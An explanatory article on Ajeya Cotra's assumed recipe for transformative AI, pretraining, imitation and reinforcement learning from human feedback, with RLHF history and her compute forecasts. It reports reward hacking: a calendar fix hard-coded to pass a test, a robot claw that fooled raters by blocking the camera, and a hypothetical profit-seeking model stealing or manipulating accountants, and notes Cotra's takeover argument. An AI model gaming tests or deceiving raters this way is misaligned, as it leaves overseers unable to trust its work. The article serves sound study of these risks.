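# Human feedback on diverse tasks as the assumed training recipe for transformative AI

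## What transformative AI and training by reward mean

Human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) is a recipe for building very powerful AI, which the forecaster Ajeya Cotra described in July 2022. A company first trains one large neural network to predict text and other data, then to copy what people do at a computer. Finally, the network learns by trial and error on many kinds of hard task. In this stage it receives numerical rewards, some from people who judge its work and some from measured results such as a game score, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

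Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, called this the most straightforward route she could imagine working "with very little innovation in techniques". She mainly argued that it would probably end in an AI takeover unless developers took specific measures to prevent one. Readers can judge her guess about the training separately from that argument.

### Transformative AI and PASTA

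The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the rough definition: AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version, under which any one of three things would be enough:

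- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI systems that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

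Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect on the world. The better-known term "artificial general intelligence" refers to a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. A system that could only read papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would not meet that definition, but it could still be transformative if it sped up science enough.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Cotra quantified the idea by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, saying that economic growth had risen from roughly 0.1% a year before it to roughly 1% after it. The same tenfold increase today would take growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. (An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in under three at 30%.) Her test is whether AI systems could cause that increase if their owners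 sold them wherever they were profitable. A government that kept such a system for military use would therefore have transformative AI even if growth didn't change.

In the 2022 essay, she had one path to that outcome in mind, an explosion in scientific and technological research. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, published in August 2021, had already described the kind of AI that would set it off, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. PASTA can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, and it could be one system or many working together.

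To illustrate how transformative AI might be trained, Karnofsky imagined an AI playing a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves would include downloading papers and designing experiments, and a panel of human judges would rate how fast its work was advancing science. Karnofsky called this wildly impractical. He expected separate AIs to learn separate roles, with some trained as judges and others as managers, and he did not expect them all to come from a single deliberate project. Cotra's essay is closer to the imagined game. For simplicity, she supposed that one company would train one "scientist model" to do remote research work from an ordinary computer, though she too thought that in reality there would be more specialisation.

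Karnofsky regarded the word "all" as the weakest point in his case, and in *Weak point in "most important century"* he considered the worry that AI might automate only 99% of what scientific and technological advance requires. By the time of the Future of Life Institute interview, Cotra's answer was that automating software engineering might be enough to begin with, because it would speed up AI research, which would then produce systems that could do the rest.

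The people behind these ideas knew each other well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and managed Cotra there. Cotra's earlier forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, although she warned against reading it as their view. Christiano had helped to develop training from human feedback, and in the 2022 essay Cotra named him as the greatest influence on her thinking about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. She credited many of the essay's key arguments to Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, started from almost the same assumptions in *The Alignment Problem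 from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), which cites Cotra. That paper assumes a single large model, pretrained and then rewarded according to human feedback on a wide range of computer tasks.

### Three kinds of training, and one bug

Suppose a calendar program has a function that returns the number of days in a month, but it returns 28 for every February. One of the project's automatic tests checks that the function returns 29 for February 2024, and this test fails. A company wants an AI assistant that can fix this bug.

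The assistant is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. All three kinds of training change those numbers by gradient descent, but they differ in what counts as a better output. In gradient descent, engineers feed in an example, compare the output with what they wanted, and shift every number slightly so that the network would have done a bit better. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

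In **pretraining**, better means predicting more accurately what comes next in huge quantities of text, code and perhaps video. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the data already contains them. Cotra argues that this simple exercise produces general ability because crude statistics can't predict many genres very accurately and there is too much material to memorise, so the network has to learn the regularities behind the text. For the calendar bug, those include the grammar of the programming language and the rule for leap years, which appear in countless files and articles. But a network with only this training continues documents. Given the broken file, it may well add another function in the same careless style, as many real files do.

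**Imitation training** changes the target to the action a person took in the same situation. Cotra suggested that the data might come from screen captures and keystrokes logged on company employees' laptops. The network receives what was on a programmer's screen, and training pushes it towards the key the programmer pressed. After enough of this, the assistant will open the failing test, find the function and start to edit it, much as the programmers did. It will also share their habits. If most of them misremembered the leap-year rule, imitation training won't teach the assistant the correct one.

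**Reinforcement learning** does not use model answers. The assistant acts and receives a numerical score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Karnofsky's illustration was AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. It began with random moves and adjusted its network after each win or loss. Even random play sometimes produces a winner in chess, but an assistant that pressed random keys would almost never repair a calendar function, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. That is why prediction and imitation come first. They train the network until some of its attempts succeed, and reinforcement learning can then favour those attempts.

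### Episodes and the sum that training maximises

Cotra uses a few standard terms to describe the last stage. An *observation* is what the model receives, which in her simplified picture is an image of a computer screen. An *action* is what the model does in response, such as pressing a key or doing nothing. A *timestep* consists of an observation, an action, the next observation and sometimes a *reward*, which is a number. An *episode* is a series of timesteps that makes up one complete attempt at a task. Episodes can vary in length, as chess games do.

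Training aims to make one quantity as large as possible: the discounted sum of the rewards from the present timestep to the end of the episode. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this sum the return. (Cotra simply calls it "reward".) Write r₀ for the reward at the first timestep, r₁ for the next, and so on. The return is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

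where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineers choose. If γ is 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. If γ is smaller, later rewards count for less.

At the level of single keystrokes the calendar repair would take hundreds of timesteps, so let each action be a larger chunk of work:

1. The assistant runs the test and reads the error message. Reward: 0.
2. It rewrites the function, and the file loads without a syntax error. Reward: 1.
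3. It submits the repair, and the repair succeeds. Reward: 10.

With γ at 0.9, the return for the episode is

0 + (0.9 × 1) + (0.9² × 10) = 0 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 9.

Reading the error message earned no reward, but training can still reinforce it because it was part of an episode with a return of 9. This matters a great deal in practice, because in many tasks every reward before the last is zero. Discounting also favours speed. If the assistant had taken two extra timesteps before submitting, the discounted value of the final reward of 10 would have been about 6.6, and the return would have been about 7.5. The goal of training is to raise the average return over a very large number of episodes.

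The sum stops at the end of the episode. If the repair breaks another part of the program a week later, the return is still 9, and training will keep encouraging similar repairs. To change this, the engineers would have to run longer episodes or have someone estimate the later consequences and include that estimate in the reward.

Training maximises the return, but that is a fact about the procedure and doesn't imply that the assistant wants a high return. Cotra treated that as an open question. A model trained this way might end up pursuing reward, or with other motives that had happened to earn reward during training.

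### A person's judgment and a measured result

Somebody still has to decide that the repair was worth 10. For software, Cotra listed several possible grounds: how efficiently the code runs, whether a compiler or a human reviewer catches bugs in it, and how good its style looks to experienced programmers. A computer can measure some of these without anyone looking at the code. The others need a *rater*, a person who inspects the work and gives an opinion. Training often uses a second model that learns to predict what raters would say.

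In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra summed up the recipe as training on diverse tasks "with a variety of human feedback and automated rewards". She put "human feedback" in the name because she expected people's judgments to be essential and because they were the more disputed part. She said many researchers already thought purely automatic rewards were risky but were fairly relaxed about human ones. The two sources also overlap. Cotra compared the model to an employee whose boss uses sales figures to form an opinion of the work. Raters might likewise accept a game score as the whole reward but overrule it if the model had cheated.

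On the calendar bug the two can come apart quite easily. Suppose the final 10 points are split, 5 for passing the February 2024 test and 5 for the approval of a reviewer who reads the code but does not run it. Here are four repairs the assistant might submit:

| Repair | Test | Reviewer | Final reward | Bug fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 29 if the year is 2024, otherwise 28 | Passes | Rejects | 5 | No |
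| Full leap-year rule, neatly written, with a mistyped name that crashes it | Fails | Approves | 5 | No |
| Returns 29 whenever the year divides by 4 | Passes | Approves | 10 | Not quite |
| Full leap-year rule, working | Passes | Approves | 10 | Yes |

If the test were the only source of reward, the first repair would earn as much as the last. This is a small case of *reward hacking*, gaining high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Agents trained on measured rewards have long done this. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, an October 2021 essay, Cotra worried about a case with higher stakes, in which a capable enough model trained to maximise quarterly profits might find that the easiest way to do so was to steal, or to manipulate whoever kept the accounts.

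A reviewer would catch the first repair at a glance. This is the case for human judgment, since people can object to things that nobody thought to measure. But a reviewer who only reads the code would miss the second repair. In the best-known real example, a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball. As Ngo and colleagues retell it, the human supervisors were judging from a camera view, and the system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which they rewarded because it looked like a grasp.

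The third repair is wrong but not deceptive. It treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, but century years count only if they are divisible by 400, so 2100 will not be one. The test doesn't cover 2100, and a reviewer may well forget the exception. Both sources then give full marks, so adding their scores doesn't help, and training doesn't favor the correct repair over the nearly correct one. Somebody has to write a test for 2100 or find a reviewer who knows the calendar better.

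## 2017 to early 2022: the techniques the recipe combined

Paul Christiano later recalled that most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. A program that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of experience, and nobody could pay people to score all of it. By the time Cotra published her recipe in July 2022, OpenAI had trained a leading language model on human judgments, and developers had tried the recipe's other techniques on leading systems.

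Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He first considered an experiment with a program in place of the human rater, to show that a practical amount of feedback was enough. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people would be more compelling.

### Two clips at a time

The experiment became a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round the cost by training a second network, the reward model, to predict which behaviour a rater would prefer. People then had to judge less than 1% of what the learning program, or agent, did. The reward model scored the rest. Three processes ran at the same time:

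1. The agent acted in a simulator or a video game, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards behaviour that the reward model scored highly.
2. The software picked pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. A rater chose the better clip, called a tie or answered "can't tell".
3. The software refitted the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

Most of the raters were contractors who had read a short guide to each task. Their basic instruction was to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and each comparison took three to five seconds on average. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores.

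They tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the usual score from the agent. On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the real score. The games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the agents learned a good deal in most of them, but in Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human judgments did better than one trained with the same learning method on the real score. Raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while an agent that relied on the score had to overtake one by chance before it was rewarded.

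The method also worked on a task that had no score. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 human comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

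So rating had become affordable, at least for tasks like these. Christiano and colleagues estimated that for an Atari game, the computing cost about $25 and the five hours of rating cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. But these tasks were easy to judge, since almost anyone can see whether a robot has fallen over. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Amodei said the results were limited for the moment to very simple environments.

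Even there, training could go wrong. In one variant, the researchers used computer-generated judgments and gathered all the comparisons at the start. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal of the game, and no new comparisons came in to correct it.

The claw that only appeared to grasp a ball came from the same project. It fooled the raters, so more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let raters judge depth. That worked for this robot, but only because someone had noticed that the claw wasn't grasping the ball.

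### From a rater's choice to a reward

A rater's choice shows only which of two items is better, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each. Christiano and colleagues converted choices into numbers using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Just as the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other, the difference between two items' predicted rewards gives the chance that a rater will prefer one to the other.

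Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards that the reward model predicts for A and B. (For a video clip, each is a sum over the moments in the clip.) Then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so researchers can set the zero point anywhere.

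Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = −ln P(the option the rater chose)

Suppose a rater is comparing two summaries of a forum post whose author is nervous about a first date at the beach and wants tips. Summary A mentions the request for tips and summary B leaves it out. The reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, so it predicts that the rater will choose A with probability 0.73.

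- If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. Training widens the gap between the two rewards a little.
- If the rater chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training narrows the gap, and the push is about 2.7 times as strong because the choice was more surprising.

If many raters see this pair and 73% of them choose A, the effects of their choices on the gap cancel out and it stays at 1. The reward model therefore learns how often raters prefer A, which may not match how much better A is. If nearly every rater makes the same mistake, the gap becomes large and wrong.

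Raters also make occasional mistakes, even when one option is plainly better. To allow for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. No choice then has a predicted probability below 5%, so the loss from a single mistake can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.0.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, and these may be unlike anything the reward model was trained on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which describes OpenAI's first use of the method on language models, gives an example. A model trained to produce positive-sounding text without any safeguard continued a love story with gibberish that included "easily easily easily".

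The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the full reward for a summary y of a post x as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model would now write this summary, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before reinforcement learning began. The researchers choose β, which sets the strength of the penalty. By the time reinforcement learning began, the pretrained model had already been trained to imitate summaries written by people, so the penalty keeps it close to ordinary human summaries.

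Summary A scores 1.5, and training has made it 20 times as likely as before. With β set to 0.1 for illustration, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, which leaves a reward of 1.2. If a string of nonsense scored 3.0 but training had made it ten trillion times as likely, the penalty would be 0.1 × ln 10¹³, or about 3.0, which would leave almost no reward.

A penalty that is too weak doesn't prevent the problem. Stiennon and colleagues trained models with different values of the penalty weight β and asked people to judge the summaries. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With heavier training, the predicted reward kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and eventually summaries with a higher predicted reward tended to be worse.

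### Summaries, web searches and instructions

Christiano had meant to apply the method to language early on, but a prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. In the 2019 version, raters liked summaries that copied heavily from the source, but the researchers thought the results were fairly poor.

Stiennon and colleagues therefore worked more closely with their raters, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answering their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers thank 36 contractors by name. The raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the published data contains 64,832 comparisons. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

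Raters preferred the resulting model's summaries to those by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. That model had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A model several times larger, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, reached 43%. Some of the gain came from the models learning to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred the summaries of the best model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time. That model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although its summary training had used only Reddit posts.

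An answer to an open question is much harder to check than a summary of a short post. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried to make this manageable in *WebGPT* by having the model cite its sources. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model, a text-only web browser and questions that came mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". At each step the model received a description of the current page and issued a command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer based on the passages it had quoted.

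Fifty-six contractors provided about 6,000 demonstrations of how to use the browser and 21,500 comparisons between answers. Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. Each comparison took about ten minutes, up from a few seconds in 2017. At that rate, 21,500 comparisons come to nearly 3,600 hours. Raters didn't have to research the facts themselves and only judged whether claims were common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference. Nakano and colleagues warned that this gave models an incentive to pick references that raters would find convincing, even if those references did not fairly represent the evidence.

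Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. But this model was trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. Raters preferred these selected answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. In the same comparison, they preferred answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning only 58% of the time, and combining reinforcement learning with selection brought little further benefit. WebGPT was therefore good evidence for reward models but rather weak evidence for reinforcement learning.

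InstructGPT was a stronger example of training with human feedback on diverse tasks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to carry out many kinds of written requests. Most of these requests, or prompts, came from OpenAI's customers, and contractors wrote others. In the reward-model data, 46% of the customers' prompts were for open-ended writing, 12% were general questions and 11% were requests for ideas. The rest included chat, rewriting and summarisation. Christiano co-wrote the paper, though he later argued that someone would have eventually adopted the technique anyway.

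The work followed the same order as Cotra's later recipe. About 40 contractors supplied the human data for three stages:

- For imitation training, the researchers used about 13,000 prompts with answers that contractors had written.
- For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking nine answers settles 36 pairs.
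- For reinforcement learning, the researchers used another 31,000 prompts without any human judgments. The reward model scored every answer.

The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group, who had supplied no training data, agreed with one another 77% of the time and liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did. The second group's ratings help show whether the model had learned the particular tastes of the people who trained it.

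Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a few worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They also preferred InstructGPT to a model with only the imitation training about 73% of the time, a much larger gain from reinforcement learning than WebGPT had shown. InstructGPT could also follow some instructions about code and in languages other than English, though both were rare in the human data used to train it.

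Reinforcement learning also made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining into the last stage.

They also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, and raters preferred InstructGPT to these models nearly 80% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that the collections favoured tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Human judgment therefore looked hard to avoid for a company that wanted a model to do many kinds of work.

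### Long games with automatic scores

InstructGPT received a reward after every reply, whereas an agent in the most ambitious game-playing projects of the time might make thousands of decisions before it learned whether it had won. Those projects also provide the best early evidence on training by imitation before reinforcement learning.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations by expert players with human comparisons between clips. Its agents, trained without the game scores, beat imitation alone in seven of nine Atari games and outplayed humans in two.

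DeepMind's AlphaStar did something similar on a far larger scale, with an automatic reward. It plays StarCraft II, a game in which players build an economy and an army while much of the map is hidden from them. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to predict the players' actions in 971,000 recorded human games. This alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It then played against other versions of itself, with an undiscounted reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The final version, in 2019, ranked above 99.8% of players.

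Imitation supplied early successes to build on, as with the calendar bug, and also helped with strategies that take time to become effective. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, since it doesn't yet know how to use them. Reinforcement learning would discourage building aircraft long before the agent became good at using them. Human games provide examples of the whole strategy. AlphaStar's training also included a penalty for drifting from its imitation-trained version, much like the one for language models, which kept the agent from abandoning these strategies.

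Vinyals and colleagues tested this on a single map with a simplified setup. Agents reached an Elo-style rating of 149 without human data, 1,020 when they started from imitation, and 1,400 with both imitation and the drift penalty. DeepMind (2019) expected that the methods could work in many other fields.

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, without imitation. It trained for ten months by playing against current and older versions of itself. In April 2019 it beat the world champions in a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 characters. A typical game lasts about 45 minutes, in which the system takes about 20,000 steps, so a reward only at the end would have given it little to learn from for most of the game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added smaller rewards for events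 such as gathering resources, and penalties for setbacks. Team members who knew the game chose these at the start, and a computer then calculated them in every game.

This project also gave some early evidence about long episodes. The researchers defined an agent's horizon as the time per step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With steps of 0.133 seconds, a six-minute horizon requires a γ of about 0.9996, and a reward six minutes away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. An agent trained with a three-minute horizon won more often after the researchers continued its training with longer horizons. The gains shrank but continued up to the longest horizons they tried, between six and twelve minutes.

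Automatic scoring made all this practice possible. DeepMind ran 16,000 StarCraft matches at once for each agent in training, and no team of raters could have watched them.

### How far the combination had gone

By early 2022 nobody had published a system that combined human feedback, many kinds of task and long episodes. InstructGPT covered a wide range of requests, but each episode was a single reply. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five handled long episodes, but each played only one game, and software could tell who had won. WebGPT, which used a browser and could take dozens of actions before it answered, came closest to the computer worker that Cotra described, but it only answered questions.

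| System | Source of the reward | Kinds of task | Length of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and Atari agents of Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Raters, through a reward model | One per agent, with 15 standard tasks and three new behaviours in all | Continuous play in Atari and fixed lengths for robots; raters saw 1–2 seconds at a time |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | Game result, plus automatic rewards for following human strategies | One game | About 10 minutes, with thousands of actions |
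| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Game result and events, under a formula the team wrote | One game | About 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps |
| Summarisation model of Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Raters, through a reward model | One | One summary, of up to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Raters, through a reward model | One, answering questions with a browser | At most 20–100 browsing actions, then one answer |
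| InstructGPT, 2022 | Raters, through a reward model | Nine named categories of language task, plus "other" | One reply to one prompt |

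## 2020 to August 2022: how task length set the forecast cost of training

A model needs more training when feedback on its actions takes longer to arrive. In her 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra named the length of this delay as her biggest source of uncertainty about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. She based her estimates on biological quantities, or "anchors", chiefly the processing power of the human brain. Her median estimates for a roughly brain-sized model ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ arithmetic operations, depending on how long the model had to run before anyone could tell whether a change had improved it. AlphaStar, the training run that used the most computation in 2019, took about 10²³ operations.

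### The formula

Cotra estimated the computation as

training computation = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the model does per *subjective second*, the amount of experience a person would get through in a second. For a language model, that is a few words of reading. She measured F in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. F was about 10¹⁶ FLOP in her central case, ten times her estimate for the brain.

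H is the *effective horizon length*, which Cotra defined as how much experience it typically takes to be reasonably sure whether a small change has made the model better or worse. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, traces this definition to the 2020 report. Cotra measured H in subjective seconds. In pretraining, a language model's prediction can be checked against the real text at every word, so H is about one second. If a model spends years on a novel and gets feedback only at the end, H could be years.

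The model needs KP^α samples, each H seconds long. P is the number of parameters, and Cotra estimated the constants K and α from theory and from the data needs of existing models. Training a larger model therefore takes more computation, both because the model does more computation per second and because it needs more samples.

Suppose a company wants a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra guessed that this would take a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with at least 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. She used 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, so the model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 samples, or about 65 billion. Keep all of that fixed and change only the horizon:

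- With a horizon of one second, training takes 10¹¹ × 1 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ = 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. At her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that costs about $65,000.
- With a horizon of one hour, it takes 3,600 times as much, or about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cost is now about $230 million.

Cotra assumed a task length of one hour, since people need several hours to get good at a new game, and she rounded the training cost to $200 million. She thought such a model would be expensive and not particularly valuable, which could explain why nobody had trained one.

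The effective horizon can be much shorter than an episode. One of Cotra's examples was a model that handles customer service calls. A call lasts a few minutes, but much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and it can learn that almost word by word. The right reply to a customer also usually depends on the last few sentences and not on how the call will end. (Her plan for training this model, in July 2020, already had the three stages of the 2022 recipe, with transcripts of human representatives to imitate and ratings of its calls as the source of reward.)

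### Learning to learn

Cotra expected long horizons mainly because existing models learned slowly. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, while AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 400,000 years. GPT-3's pretraining was equivalent to about 3,000 years of reading, but it was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that depends on language. Gradient descent applies the same simple rule to every piece of data, whereas a person can reason about what a particular surprise implies.

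In 2020 she thought that a single transformative model would have to learn roughly as efficiently as a person. To replace workers across the economy, it would have to learn new jobs as it went. To speed up science more than tenfold, it would have to master new ideas with very little help, because human researchers couldn't keep up. She doubted that anyone would soon write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand. She thought researchers were more likely to produce one by *meta-learning*, which means using gradient descent to train a model that then has its own, faster way of learning.

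The horizon is long when a model is trained to learn quickly. Comparing how quickly two models learn a trade requires letting both of them learn it, so a single sample can take months. Cotra suggested a "naive" default horizon of months or years, based roughly on the length of the generations over which evolution had selected animals for their ability to learn.

For such training, the company would have to run the model far faster than real time, because nobody could wait years for each sample. People could therefore take part in only a tiny proportion of the model's experience. Cotra imagined many copies of a model competing and cooperating in simulated worlds over episodes lasting several subjective years. She also allowed for ordinary tasks with rarer feedback, such as a person's verdict on a theorem the model had spent years trying to prove.

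The argument from evolution is only a loose reason to think that learning ability might need long samples, because the length of an animal's generation depends on many things besides how long it takes to tell which animals learn well. Cotra didn't put most of her weight on it.

### Seconds, hours or years

She divided the possible horizons into three ranges of equal width on a logarithmic scale, each spanning a factor of 1,000:

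| Range | Effective horizon | Median horizon | Median training computation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | About 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

(The report's text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, but its stated median and width both imply 12 days.) She assigned the other 35% to three further biological comparisons and to the possibility that all her estimates were too low.

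Cotra favored the medium range because she could see several ways to shorten a horizon of months or years. One was human feedback, since raters who know which actions usually turn out well can reward them at once, just as a parent can praise a child for brushing their teeth today without waiting ten years for the dentist's verdict. This works best if the reward model can be much smaller than the model that does the work, because a smaller reward model needs relatively few human judgments. Imitating experts also shortens the horizon, because an expert's next step already reflects what the expert knows about the long run.

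Another option was to break a long decision into short reasoning steps, train the model on those steps, and then train it to reach the final answer directly. AlphaZero had learned in roughly this way, by searching many possible moves and then adjusting its network towards the result of the search. Some skills might also carry over from short tasks to long ones. For example, a large model that has practised arithmetic on numbers of many sizes may learn rules that work on numbers of any length.

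A long skill may also need very few samples. In Cotra's toy example, a simulated body is hard to control, and the agent earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 timesteps. Learning to move is complicated, but the agent can tell within a timestep or so whether it is moving. "Keep going left" takes 10,000 timesteps to test but is a very simple thing to learn. Suppose the agent needs a million samples for moving and ten for the direction. The average horizon is then

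(1,000,000 × 1 + 10 × 10,000) / 1,000,010 ≈ 1.1 timesteps.

So a task can be long and still take little compute to train on. But the average is very sensitive to the mix of sample lengths. If 1% of the samples have to last a year, the average is at least 3.65 days, however short the rest are. Cotra also tried a model in which each timescale, from shortest to longest, gets a fixed share of the data not yet assigned. If that share was 80%, so that the shortest timescale got 80% of the data and the next got 80% of the remainder, the effective horizon was 15 minutes. If it was 20%, the effective horizon was 4.4 years. Nobody knew the right share, and Cotra thought that different intuitions about it explained much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she had talked to.

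She expected researchers to need time to develop these methods, so she found horizons of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

### The August 2022 update

In August 2022, soon after publishing the training recipe, Cotra revised her forecast. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) brought her median date for transformative AI forward by a decade:

| | 2020 | August 2022 |
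|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Probability by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Date by which she gave 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| Median date | About 2050 | About 2040 |

Moving from 15% to 35% roughly triples the odds. To justify that, her new evidence and arguments would have to be about three times as likely in a world that gets transformative AI by 2036 as in a world that doesn't.

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, but now automating most machine-learning research and engineering seemed enough. If the field were ten years away from an AI scientist and acquired AI developers that made it ten times as fast, the AI scientist would be about one year away. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them,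 and Cotra also thought AI research was unusually well suited to training on short tasks.

That led to her next reason, that the first transformative models might not have to learn new things efficiently. She still lacked good evidence that training a model to do so, known as meta-learning, would take little compute. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, such as English sentences followed by French translations, but a model that already knows both languages has very little to learn from them. She was also unimpressed by EfficientZero, a program known for learning Atari games from about two hours of play each. In that time it learned facts such as "the paddle moves left to right", which a person watching the game would probably grasp in 15 to 60 seconds. A model that trained on many games and then learned a new one decently in a few hours would have been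 better evidence, but she hadn't seen one.

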